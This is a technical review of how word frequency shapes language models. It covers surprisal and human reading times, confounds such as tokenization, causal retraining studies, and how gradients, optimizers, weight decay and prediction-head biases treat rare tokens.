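Memorisation can exaggerate the tendency of larger models to match human reading times worse, but it does not explain it. Many of the texts used in reading experiments are available online, so large models may have memorised them. To test this, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, trained three new models on about 21 billion tokens that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any of the test passages. The larger models still matched reading times worse on all five corpora. When the researchers trained the models on the test passages, the size effect became stronger. Their largest model had only 162 million parameters, so this experiment covers the small end of the range of model sizes.

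Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch more generally to differences in knowledge and memory between large models and people. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model is likely to give "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers have never learned the fact or have forgotten it. Large models can also retrieve a word from thousands of words earlier in a text, long after a reader would have forgotten it. These differences would explain why rare words, especially names, cause so much of the mismatch.

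Oh and Linzen acknowledge that the evidence is observational and preliminary. They propose testing readers on the relevant facts and timing the same people as they read sentences that contain those facts. Limiting a model's memory has had mixed results. Several studies found that making models rely more on recent words improved the match with reading times. But Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, found that giving models a memory that fades as human memory does made the match worse.

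### Do readers follow simpler statistics?

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) gives a different explanation. Readers' eyes spend less than 250 milliseconds on an average word before moving on, and the brain has to start planning that movement even earlier. Readers may not have time to work out the full meaning of the preceding text, so reading times may mostly reflect simple statistics such as how often one word follows another.

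To test this, they measured how closely surprisal from each saved version of Pythia resembled surprisal calculated from n-gram counts. The versions that most resembled word-pair counts also matched reading times best. For the time people spend on a word before first leaving it, the correlation between resemblance to word-pair counts and match to reading times was 0.99 in Provo and 0.97 in GECO. The correlations were weaker for single-word frequency, at 0.74 and 0.38. In another model family, Gemstone, resemblance to single-word frequency predicted the match to reading times almost as well as resemblance to word-pair counts.

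These correlations could arise without a causal link, because both the resemblance to n-gram counts and the match with reading times rise and then fall during training. The n-gram explanation is also compatible with much of what Oh and colleagues found. For example, a model that relies on word-pair counts could not predict "Tupelo" from "Elvis Presley" several words earlier.

The most recent test shows that the size effect depends on the text. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 30 billion tokens. The table shows how much each model's surprisal late in training improved predictions of total reading time, measured as a gain in log-likelihood. Higher is better, but figures are comparable only within a row.

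| Text | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models did better throughout on the novel. The n-gram explanation does not account for the difference between the texts, because the largest model's resemblance to three-word counts fell by the same amount on both, while its match with total reading time fell from its peak by 3% on the novel and 24% on the news reports. Genre alone is unlikely to explain the difference either, because the English GECO corpus is also a detective novel and larger models did worse on it. A decline might still appear in bigger Chinese models, though, since 12 of the 25 English models tested in 2024 were larger than the largest Chinese one.

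### Human-like predictions inside large models

Large models may still contain predictions that resemble a reader's. A model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers normally calculate surprisal from the last one. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) also calculated it from the inner layers of 21 models. On the Natural Stories reading times, layers 20% to 40% of the way through improved the regression more than three times as much as the final fifth of layers did. With the best layer from each model, larger models generally matched human data at least as well as smaller ones.

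Larger models usually have more layers, so picking the best layer gives them more chances of a good result. But in most of the large models, more than half of the inner layers beat the best last-layer result from the same family, so the finding does not depend on a few layers that did well by chance.

In the Dundee data, switching from the last layer to the best inner layer reduced errors most on rarer and longer words. Surprisal from early layers was also closer to simple word-pair statistics, which is consistent with the last layers adding the knowledge that makes rare words too easy to predict.

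Results from brain measurements are mixed. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that larger models are also worse at predicting brain scans, but Kuribayashi and colleagues cite studies in which larger models better predicted an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

### Metaphor novelty and the frequency confound

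Surprisal also correlates with how novel people find a metaphor. People tend to rate metaphors such as "fill the quota" as conventional and ones such as "the arrested water shone and danced" as novel. The correlation could arise because novel metaphors are less predictable in context, or because they use rarer words, which also have higher surprisal. Momen and Zarrieß compared the two explanations using human novelty ratings for their 15,155 metaphorical words.

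Word frequency correlated more strongly with novelty ratings than surprisal from any of the models did. Rarer words got higher novelty ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.66 using wordfreq and 0.63 using counts from Pythia's training data. For surprisal, the correlation was 0.45 with the smallest fully trained Pythia model and 0.31 with the largest.

The published correlations also allow an estimate of how much surprisal adds once frequency is held constant. If *s* is surprisal, *n* is novelty and *f* is rarity (the negative logarithm of frequency), the partial correlation is

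$$r_{sn\cdot f} = \frac{r_{sn} - r_{sf}\,r_{nf}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sf}^2)(1-r_{nf}^2)}}.$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the figures for frequency in the training data.

| Pythia model | Surprisal and novelty | Surprisal and rarity | Surprisal and novelty, frequency held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, after 1 step | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 70M, after 128 steps | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
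| 70M, after 1,000 steps | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 70M, fully trained | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 1.4B, fully trained | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 12B, fully trained | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

Frequency therefore accounts for most of the link between surprisal and novelty. The match with human ratings peaked after 128 training steps, when the model had seen about 268 million tokens and its surprisal ranked the words almost exactly as a frequency list would. A researcher who chose this version because it agreed best with people would have chosen a model whose surprisal measures little more than word frequency. Momen and Zarrieß followed only the 70-million-parameter model through training, so the timing may differ in larger models.

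Predictability may still be related to novelty. Pythia calculates a word's surprisal only from the words before it, but the novelty of "arrested" in "the arrested water" depends on the word after it. Frequency may also be part of what makes a metaphor novel, since a rare word has had fewer chances to become a familiar metaphor. If so, holding frequency constant would remove some of the novelty that the ratings are supposed to measure.

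A number calculated from a language model can thus largely measure word frequency, even when researchers intend it to measure something else. As a basic check, researchers can test how well frequency alone predicts the same data and how much the model's number adds. This may not be enough, since the reading-time regressions controlled for frequency and their errors still grew most on rare words.

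## Is frequency the cause, or something that goes with it?

Retraining a model with altered word frequencies changes its behaviour, so frequency causes at least some of the differences in how models handle common and rare words. But most published frequency effects come from comparing different words, and common and rare words also differ in many other ways. A confound is a property that varies with frequency and could produce the effect attributed to frequency.

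### How rare words differ from common ones

**Length.** Rare words tend to be longer, as "catamaran" is longer than "boat". *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared when children and four types of language model learn words, and found separate effects of frequency and length. Both learned frequent words earlier. Children also learned shorter words earlier, but the models learned longer words earlier, even though they had no information about length. One possible reason is that short words tend to have more meanings, which may make them slower to learn.

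A tokenizer that keeps "boat" whole might split "catamaran" into three pieces. The model then has to combine the pieces, which may cause errors even if the word appeared often in its training data.

**Contexts.** Rare words usually appear in fewer kinds of text. Even words found in similar numbers of documents can differ in this way. For example, "perjury" is largely confined to legal discussions, while "horrific" is not (*The effects of contextual diversity on lexical processing*). In language models, *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) found only extremely small effects of contextual diversity, the variety of contexts in which a word appears. These effects are hard to isolate because measures of context correlate highly with frequency and number of meanings (*Contextual diversity during word learning through reading benefits generalisation of learned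 meanings*).

**Part of speech and meaning.** The most common English words are mainly function words such as "the" and "of", while rare words are largely nouns and names, so comparing common words with rare ones also compares parts of speech. Positive words are also more common than negative ones, which explained part of reward models' apparent preference for common words.

A little-known poet's name is rare in training data, but the poet's birthplace may also be disputed or poorly documented, so rarity may not be the only reason a model gets it wrong. One person or place can also have several names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models sometimes answer inconsistently when a question uses a different name for the same entity. A model could therefore answer correctly when a question uses an entity's common name but wrongly when it uses a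 rare one.

### Holding a confound fixed

The table below uses invented data to show how a confound can produce a frequency effect. A model answers one question about each of 100 common and 100 rare words.

| | Common words correct | Rare words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Word is one token | 81 of 90 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Word is several tokens | 6 of 10 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| All words | 87 of 100 (87%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |

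Overall, the model does 21 points better on common words than on rare ones, but there is no difference among words with the same kind of tokenization. The gap arises only because more of the rare words are split into multiple tokens.

The same adjustment can be written as a formula. If *z* is the confound, the accuracy one would expect after making every word common is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid do(\text{common})) = \sum_z P(\text{correct} \mid \text{common}, z)\,P(z).$$

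The "do" marks a property that someone sets rather than observes. In the table, 55% of all words are single tokens, so the formula gives 0.90 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 76.5%. The formula gives the same result for rare words.

Rarity could still cause the errors indirectly. Tokenizers split words partly because they are rare, and the splitting could cause the errors. In that case the 21 points would be a real effect of frequency, and holding the number of tokens fixed would hide it. Controlling for the number of tokens is therefore appropriate for measuring the part of frequency's effect that does not come from splitting, but not for measuring the total effect.

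Confounds can reverse a trend. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) trained models on strings from artificial languages, each generated by a machine that moves between states with set probabilities. They either let the number of times a machine used a particular transition vary naturally or forced it to an exact value without changing the machine. The two conditions gave different estimates of how frequency affects learning. In experiments with many different machines, the trend under natural variation was the opposite of the causal one, because machines that rarely used a transition also tended to differ in structure from those that used it often.

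Three claims about natural language need separate evidence:

- More occurrences of a word help a model with that word.
- The number of times two terms occur together matters more than the count of either term.
- A model leans towards an answer that is common in its training data, even when the answer is wrong.

### Do more occurrences help with a word?

The most direct test is to train the same model several times, changing how often a word appears in the training data each time. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) did this with BERT, a model that fills in blanks in text. The researchers hid the verb in each test sentence and checked whether BERT preferred the form that agreed with the subject. Some sentences came from Wikipedia, and others were grammatical but meaningless, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews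 a damaging effect", where only the subject shows whether the verb should be "review" or "reviews".

BERT had learned something close to a general rule. On nonsense sentences, its error rate was 15.6% when the subject and verb had occurred together in training and 17.6% when they never had. A model that had only memorised pairs would have been wrong half the time on pairs it had not seen.

Wei and colleagues then chose 60 verbs and removed every sentence containing them from the training data. They put back enough sentences to give each verb form a set frequency, which ranged from 1 to 10,000 across the nine models they trained. Singular and plural forms were always equally common. The error rate fell steadily as frequency rose, and BERT needed somewhere between 10 and 100 examples to learn whether a form was singular or plural.

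This is strong evidence that more occurrences help. The same verbs are rare in one model's training data and common in another's, so their length, meaning and number of tokens cannot explain the difference. The total amount of training text varied by less than 1%. But the experiment does not separate repetition from variety, since a verb with 10,000 sentences also appears in more contexts than a verb with 10.

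To find out why rare verbs caused errors, the researchers used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal representations. A probe for the verb's number made more errors on rarer forms, while a probe for the subject's number was equally accurate at every frequency. The two probes' combined error rate was close to BERT's own. BERT therefore seems to have learned the rule but not always whether a rare verb form was singular or plural.

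More recent experiments have varied the frequency of whole texts. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) inserted benchmark questions with their correct answers into the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Four repetitions gave the model an advantage of about one percentage point on those questions, and 144 repetitions gave it 19 points. This supports a causal effect of repetition on memory for particular texts, but not on knowledge of particular words.

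#### Copying random tokens

Another approach uses a task where frequency should make no difference. In Niu, Dutta and colleagues' *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), the model reads ten random tokens followed by a target token. After ten more random tokens, the original ten appear again, and the model should produce the target. This requires no facts or grammar, and the random sequence is almost certainly absent from the training data.

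Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters copied common whole words with 98.6% to 99.9% accuracy. They did worse on every band of tokens drawn from the tokenizer's full list, and accuracy generally fell towards the rare end of the list. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlation between accuracy and position in the list was −0.76. Llama models showed the same trend. This contradicts an earlier claim that models can copy patterns whatever tokens they contain.

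The gap appeared early in training, at about step 1,000, when the models first learned to copy, then shrank and levelled off at around step 20,000. Its size was similar across models. Neither more training nor more parameters removed it within the range tested.

The task rules out obscure facts and unusual grammar as explanations, but it still compares different tokens. Niu and colleagues also used each token's position in the tokenizer's list as a proxy for frequency, rather than counting tokens in the training data, because byte-pair encoding generally adds common combinations first. Later positions may contain more word fragments, foreign text or program code, which could be harder to copy for other reasons. The result fits the causal claim but is weaker evidence for it than Wei and colleagues' retraining.

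Rarity does not always make a sequence harder to learn. Bordt and Pawelczyk also inserted test strings into the training data to see which ones the model would memorise. It memorised strings of rare tokens more easily than strings of random tokens, perhaps because the rare-token strings have less in common with the rest of the training data.

### Does co-occurrence matter more than either count?

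How often a fact's subject and answer appear together usually predicts a model's accuracy better than how often each appears separately, as it did for Kandpal and colleagues' trivia questions. *LMEnt* (2025) found that accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer than with the subject's Wikipedia page views. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that OLMo recalls it. These correlations don't show what would happen if the counts changed.

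#### Estimating the effect without retraining

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) estimated causal effects from existing models. They drew a graph of the causal relationships they assumed, used it to choose which confounds to hold fixed, and applied the adjustment formula above. They also matched similar cases. For co-occurrence, they compared the two answers that appear most often with the same subject.

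Suppose "Chicago" is the place mentioned most often with Barack Obama. A model that relies on co-occurrence might answer "Chicago" whether the prompt asks for his birthplace or for another place connected to him. To detect this, the researchers included prompts that expressed a different relation but called for the same type of answer, such as a place or a company.

The table shows how much each property raised the chance that the model gave the corresponding answer, in percentage points.

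| Model | Exact sentence was in the training data | Answer is most common with the phrase | Answer is most common with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| 25 retrained BERT models, average | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.9 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

Co-occurrence with the subject had the largest effect in every model except RoBERTa. In untrained models, the effect was within half a point of zero, so it comes from training. The effect also depended heavily on the type of fact. Across the 25 retrained BERT models, it averaged almost zero for people's occupations and about 58 points for the manufacturers of products.

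These estimates assume that the graph leaves out no important confound, which Elazar and colleagues acknowledge cannot be tested. The graph does not include the answer's overall frequency, which could be a confound. A city may appear often with Obama only because it appears often overall. The study therefore supports an effect of co-occurrence but does not show that co-occurrence matters more than the terms' separate counts.

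#### Changing the documents

Retraining can test this more directly, but removing documents that contain both terms also lowers each term's own count, which is a limitation of Kandpal and colleagues' retraining test. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of removal. They identified facts that the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 had learned during short stretches of early training, then repeated those stretches with some documents replaced.

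| Documents replaced | Share of documents | Result for the chosen facts |
|---|---|---|
| Those mentioning both subject and answer | 0.5% to 4.7% | Accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above always guessing the most common answer |
| Those mentioning either one | 17.3% to 43.7% | The models did not learn the facts |

Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case. When the researchers instead moved documents mentioning both terms to an earlier point in training, the models learned more of the facts early.

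Co-occurrence therefore helps models learn facts, but it does not explain everything they learn. Documents that mention only one of the terms may also help, perhaps by linking the two through a third term. The models had also seen earlier documents containing both terms, which could account for some of what they still learned. Since the larger removal replaced far more text, the comparison cannot show how much a document with one term helps relative to a document with both.

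Nadkarni and colleagues' experiment on gender bias isolates co-occurrence better. They swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. This changed which pronouns appeared with a profession, but not how often the profession appeared. Both models then showed less bias when deciding which of two professions a pronoun referred to, a change that the professions' own frequency cannot explain.

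### Does a common answer attract the model?

A model can have learned a rare word and still predict a more common one. In Wei and colleagues' original training data, "combat" was 102 times as frequent as "combats", partly because "combat" is also a noun. On nonsense sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2% when the correct verb form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, but rose to 62.5%, worse than guessing, when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common.

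To test whether frequency caused the errors, the researchers fixed the frequency of one form of a verb at 100 or 1,000 and varied the other form's from 1 to 10,000. Errors on the fixed form rose as the other form became more common. The probe identified the fixed form as singular or plural equally well throughout, so BERT had not lost that information. Either the more common form overrode the rule, or BERT was not using a rule for these verbs.

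Elazar and colleagues' results also support this claim. The middle column of their table measures how strongly a model favors the answer that appears most often with a phrase, regardless of the subject. A model that relied on this association would give the same capital or broadcaster for many different subjects.

Frequency may affect some alternatives more than others. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, on verbs that people normally use in only one of two possible patterns. For example, people say "explain the rule to me" but rarely "explain me the rule". Tripling the frequency of the conventional pattern changed the model's preference by 0.73 on the paper's scale, while tripling that of the unconventional pattern changed it by 0.29 in the other direction. The paper concludes that sensitivity to frequency alone cannot explain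 this difference, though the test covered only ten verbs and one small model.

Frequency can also have a real effect but explain little of the variation between questions. In *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026), answer frequency was the strongest predictor of how OLMo-7B's preference for correct answers changed during training, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation that the other predictors left unexplained. The counts came from a sample about 1% as large as the model's training text, so noise in the counts for rare answers may have hidden part of the effect.

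## How does frequency shape training and the inside of the model?

Frequency affects a model through the training loss, which sums the model's errors over every token in the training text. A token that occurs a million times contributes 100,000 times as many terms to this sum as a token that occurs ten times. Models therefore learn common tokens earlier, and some of their parameters come to store how common each token is.

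### The gradient for one token

At each position, a model turns the preceding text into a list of numbers, the context vector **h**. It also has an output vector **w**ᵥ for every token *v* in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of the two vectors, and the model converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w}_v)}{\sum_u \exp(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w}_u)}.$$

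If the token that actually comes next is *y*, the loss at that position is the surprisal of *y*:

$$L = -\log p_y = -\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w}_y + \log \sum_u \exp(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w}_u).$$

The gradient is the derivative of this loss with respect to **w**ᵥ. The first term contributes −**h** if *v* is the token that came next, and nothing otherwise. The second term always contributes *p*ᵥ**h**. Together they give

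$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{w}_v} = (p_v - \mathbf{1}[v=y])\,\mathbf{h},$$

where **1**[*v* = *y*] is 1 if *v* came next and 0 if it did not. In words, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the target, times the context vector.

Training moves parameters against the gradient. When *v* comes next, its vector moves towards **h** by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*ᵥ. At every other position, it moves away from **h** by an amount proportional to *p*ᵥ.

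Suppose an untrained model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and gives each a probability of 0.00002. The table shows the total pulls and pushes over a million positions of text, assuming the probabilities stay at their starting values.

| Token's frequency | Number of pulls | Total pull | Number of pushes | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 990,000 | 19.8 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1 | 999,999 | 20.0 |

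The rare token gets one large pull and almost a million tiny pushes, which together are 20 times as strong as the pull. Its probability therefore falls at first, which weakens the pushes. If every context vector were the same, the pull and the pushes would balance once the model gave the token an average probability of one in a million, its true frequency.

At the start of training, the pushes outweigh the pulls for any token rarer than one in 50,000. Under Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, such tokens make up about 91% of this vocabulary. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports the consequence in a simple linear model, where the loss on rare classes rose before it fell.

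Models also have input vectors, which represent the tokens they read. A token's input vector changes only when the token appears in the text, so a rare token's input vector gets few updates of any kind. Some models use the same vectors for input and output.

### What the pushes do to rare tokens

Real context vectors differ, so direction matters too. A rare token is pulled a few times towards the contexts where it appears, while every other kind of context pushes it away. In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects the vectors. They trained a six-layer model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and divided the vocabulary into the most frequent 30% of tokens, the middle 50% and the rarest 20%.

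Early in training, the vectors of the rarest tokens separated from the rest. The other groups' vectors then also began to bunch together in a narrow range of directions. To test whether the rare tokens caused this, the researchers retrained the model with those tokens' vectors frozen at their random starting values.

The next table compares the two runs. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal, so lower is better. The evenness score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the vectors spread evenly in all directions.

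| Training | Perplexity, frequent tokens | Perplexity, rare tokens | Perplexity, all tokens | Evenness, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16.58 | 814 | 20.77 | 0.29 |
| Rare vectors frozen | 16.48 | 3,018 | 20.78 | 0.74 |

Freezing the rare vectors kept all the vectors more evenly spread, so the rare tokens had been distorting the others. But it made predictions of rare tokens much worse, because freezing blocked the pulls as well as the pushes. Overall perplexity hardly changed, since rare tokens make up so little of the text.

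Yu and colleagues then blocked only some of the pushes. Perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times as high when they kept the pushes from contexts where a more common token came next as when they blocked them. They built a training method that weakens these pushes according to how rare a token has recently been. In their main language-modelling test, it cut perplexity on rare tokens from 439 to 75 without changing overall perplexity. It also raised the number of different rare tokens in the model's generated text from 91 to 345, compared with 300 in human text.

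Since the tokens and the training text stayed the same, this is good evidence that the pushes themselves harm rare tokens. But the models were small, and the harm may be smaller in models trained on much more text.

### The order in which models learn tokens

*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* trained a 124-million-parameter model five times and saved 222 versions of it each time. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the model generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000, 86.5% of its completions contained the phrase "of the first". Its predictions most resembled plain token frequencies around that point, and later the statistics of two-, three-, four- and five-token sequences, in that order.

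The researchers also recorded when the model learned each of a million test tokens in context. They counted a token as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to its lowest point. Frequency was a better guide to when the model learned a token than to how well it ended up predicting it. The logarithm of token frequency explained 76% of the variation in learning time, but only 27% of the variation in final surprisal. The token's probability given the previous four tokens explained another 33 percentage points of the variation in final surprisal.

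Part of the 76% follows from the definition of learning. With a vocabulary of 50,000, random guessing gives a surprisal of 15.6 bits. Suppose a token's surprisal eventually falls to 3 bits, so that the halfway point, where it counts as learned, is 9.3 bits. If the token makes up one in 100 tokens of text, a model that predicts from token frequencies alone gives it 6.6 bits, so it counts as learned before the model uses any context. For a token that makes up one in a million, the same model gives 19.9 bits, which is worse than random guessing.

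The same early stage appears across different types of model. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* compares 1,418 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two architectures that are not transformers (the design behind most large language models). The researchers tried to predict the log probability that each version gave to a word from three properties:

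- the word's frequency
- its probability given the previous four words
- how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words

Together, these properties explain the most variation early in training, when frequency has its greatest influence. At that peak, they explain 86% to 98% of it, depending on the model. As training continues, the influence of frequency falls and that of the four-word context rises, then both level off. The share of variation they explain also drops, but it stays above 50% even in the largest models.

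Late in training, these models still gave common words more probability than the four-word context alone would justify, and smaller models did so more than larger ones. The test included only words that every model's tokenizer keeps as a single token. This excludes many rare words, so the percentages may not hold for them.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked at how the loss on a single token in context changes. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, it typically stayed on a plateau, dropped over a fairly short stretch of training and levelled off again. They fitted each curve with

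$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i))\right],$$

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls by Δ in total to a final level of ℓ^post, τ is the midpoint of the drop, and λ sets how abrupt it is. The drops had similar shapes but came at very different times. Many came early and progressively fewer came later, which is why the average loss declines smoothly even though the individual losses do not.

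More frequent tokens had earlier midpoints on average. However, Wang and colleagues did not separate frequency from other properties of the tokens. Tokens that require a longer context also had later midpoints, as did tokens in program code. A rare token in a predictable phrase might have an earlier midpoint than a common one whose prediction depends on something 300 tokens back.

### The optimizer

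An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The simplest rule, gradient descent, multiplies every gradient by the same step size. Kunstner and colleagues show why this is a problem for rare tokens with a toy example in which each token has its own separate error to reduce. If a token's relative frequency is π and the step size is α, the share of its error left after *t* steps is

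$$(1 - \alpha\pi)^t.$$

Training becomes unstable if the step size goes far above the inverse of the most common token's frequency. If that token makes up a tenth of the text, a step size of 10 removes its error in a single step. At the same step size, the error for a token that appears once per million tokens takes about 69,000 steps to halve.

Adam, an optimizer widely used for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. It divides a rare token's small gradients by a small number, so most of the effect of frequency cancels out. When Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on WikiText-103, gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on tokens of every frequency.

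They also reproduced the problem without language. They took a standard set of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images for each of ten classes, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each. They made the new images by copying existing ones and adding a small barcode in a corner. With gradient descent, the model learned the original classes but made almost no progress on the new ones, which made up half the data. With Adam, it made progress on both. On the original digits alone, both optimizers brought the loss to zero.

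The experiments mostly measure training loss, and Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that class imbalance is the only reason Adam works better. Adam also does not treat common and rare tokens equally. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) used a version of Adam, and their models still learned rare tokens more slowly.

### Weight decay

Pinto and colleagues were mainly interested in weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly towards zero at every training step. Weight decay shrinks a token's vector even when the token doesn't appear, but training moves the vector back towards the token's contexts only when it does. One would therefore expect weight decay to harm rare tokens more.

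Using a simplified mathematical model, the researchers showed that the best solution ignores tokens below a certain frequency, and that this threshold rises with weight decay. They then trained four models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews. They calculated the loss both as an average over all the text, where common tokens dominate, and as an average over the vocabulary, where every distinct token counts equally.

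| Weight decay | Loss, averaged over the text | Loss, every distinct token equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

Raising weight decay from 0 to 1.0 increased the ordinary loss by a third, but the equally weighted loss rose to about two and a half times its original level. A developer who watched only the ordinary loss would miss most of the damage to rare tokens.

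The practical harm is less clear. At a weight decay of 0.1, which is closer to what developers of large models typically use, the equally weighted loss rose by only 6%. Even at 1.0, accuracy with every distinct token counted equally fell only from 98.80% to 98.71%. Both results are for the training text, which the models had nearly memorised. Weight decay is supposed to help with new text, and Pinto and colleagues did not test whether rare tokens fare worse there too.

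### Frequency in the prediction head

A trained model needs some way to make common tokens more probable when the context gives little guidance. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found one in GPT-2 and BERT. The prediction head is the last part of the model, which converts its internal state into probabilities. Just before scoring the tokens, it adds a fixed vector **b**, a bias that is the same in every context. If **h**′ is the context vector without this bias, a token's score in GPT-2 is

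$$(\mathbf{h}' + \mathbf{b})\cdot\mathbf{w}_v = \mathbf{h}'\cdot\mathbf{w}_v + \mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{w}_v.$$

The last term does not depend on the context, so it gives each token a constant advantage or disadvantage. If **b**·**w** is 2 points higher for one token than for another, the first token's probability relative to the second is about 7.4 times what it would be if the two values were equal. In GPT-2 Small, this term had a rank correlation of 0.78 with token frequency.

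Kobayashi and colleagues tested the bias's effect by removing it and comparing each model's average predictions with the token frequencies in its training data. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero when they match exactly.

| Model | With the bias | Without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| BERT large | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
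| GPT-2 Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Removing the bias made rare tokens more probable and common ones less probable in every model. The effect was very large in GPT-2 Small and slight in the two largest versions, which still matched the overall frequencies closely. Those two must therefore represent frequency mostly outside the bias. The experiment does not show where, because it tested only the bias parameters and not the prediction head's other weights or the earlier layers.

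The stored frequencies can change with further training. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Small on abstracts of machine-learning papers raised the correlation between the bias term and token frequency in the abstracts from 0.38 to 0.62. The correlation with token frequency in the original training data fell only from 0.78 to 0.73.

Weakening the bias also makes generated text more varied. In GPT-2 Large, halving it increased the variety of words and phrases without lowering an automatic measure of similarity to human writing. In GPT-2 Small, cutting the bias to 60% of its strength lowered that measure from 0.85 to 0.18. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that weakening the bias harms larger models less because they estimate the probabilities of rare words more accurately. A simpler explanation is that the bias has less effect in larger models, so halving it changes less.

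### A frequency direction and cosine similarity

The bias term can track frequency only because the output vectors of common and rare tokens differ along the direction of **b**. This difference matters for anyone who uses the vectors to compare meanings, usually by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

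Invented vectors with three numbers each show what can go wrong. The first two numbers stand for meaning and the third for frequency.

| Word | Vector | Similarity to "doctor" | Similarity without the frequency number |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor (common) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| medico (rare, same meaning) | (1, 0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| window (common, unrelated) | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

By cosine similarity, "doctor" is closer to "window" than to its own synonym, because "doctor" and "window" are both common.

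Frequency has a smaller effect in real models, where vectors have hundreds of dimensions. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed the frequency direction from BERT base, the average cosine similarity between tokens fell from 0.15 to 0.09, so about 40% of it came from that direction. The average does not show how much the score for a particular pair would change, or whether removing the direction would bring the scores closer to human judgments.

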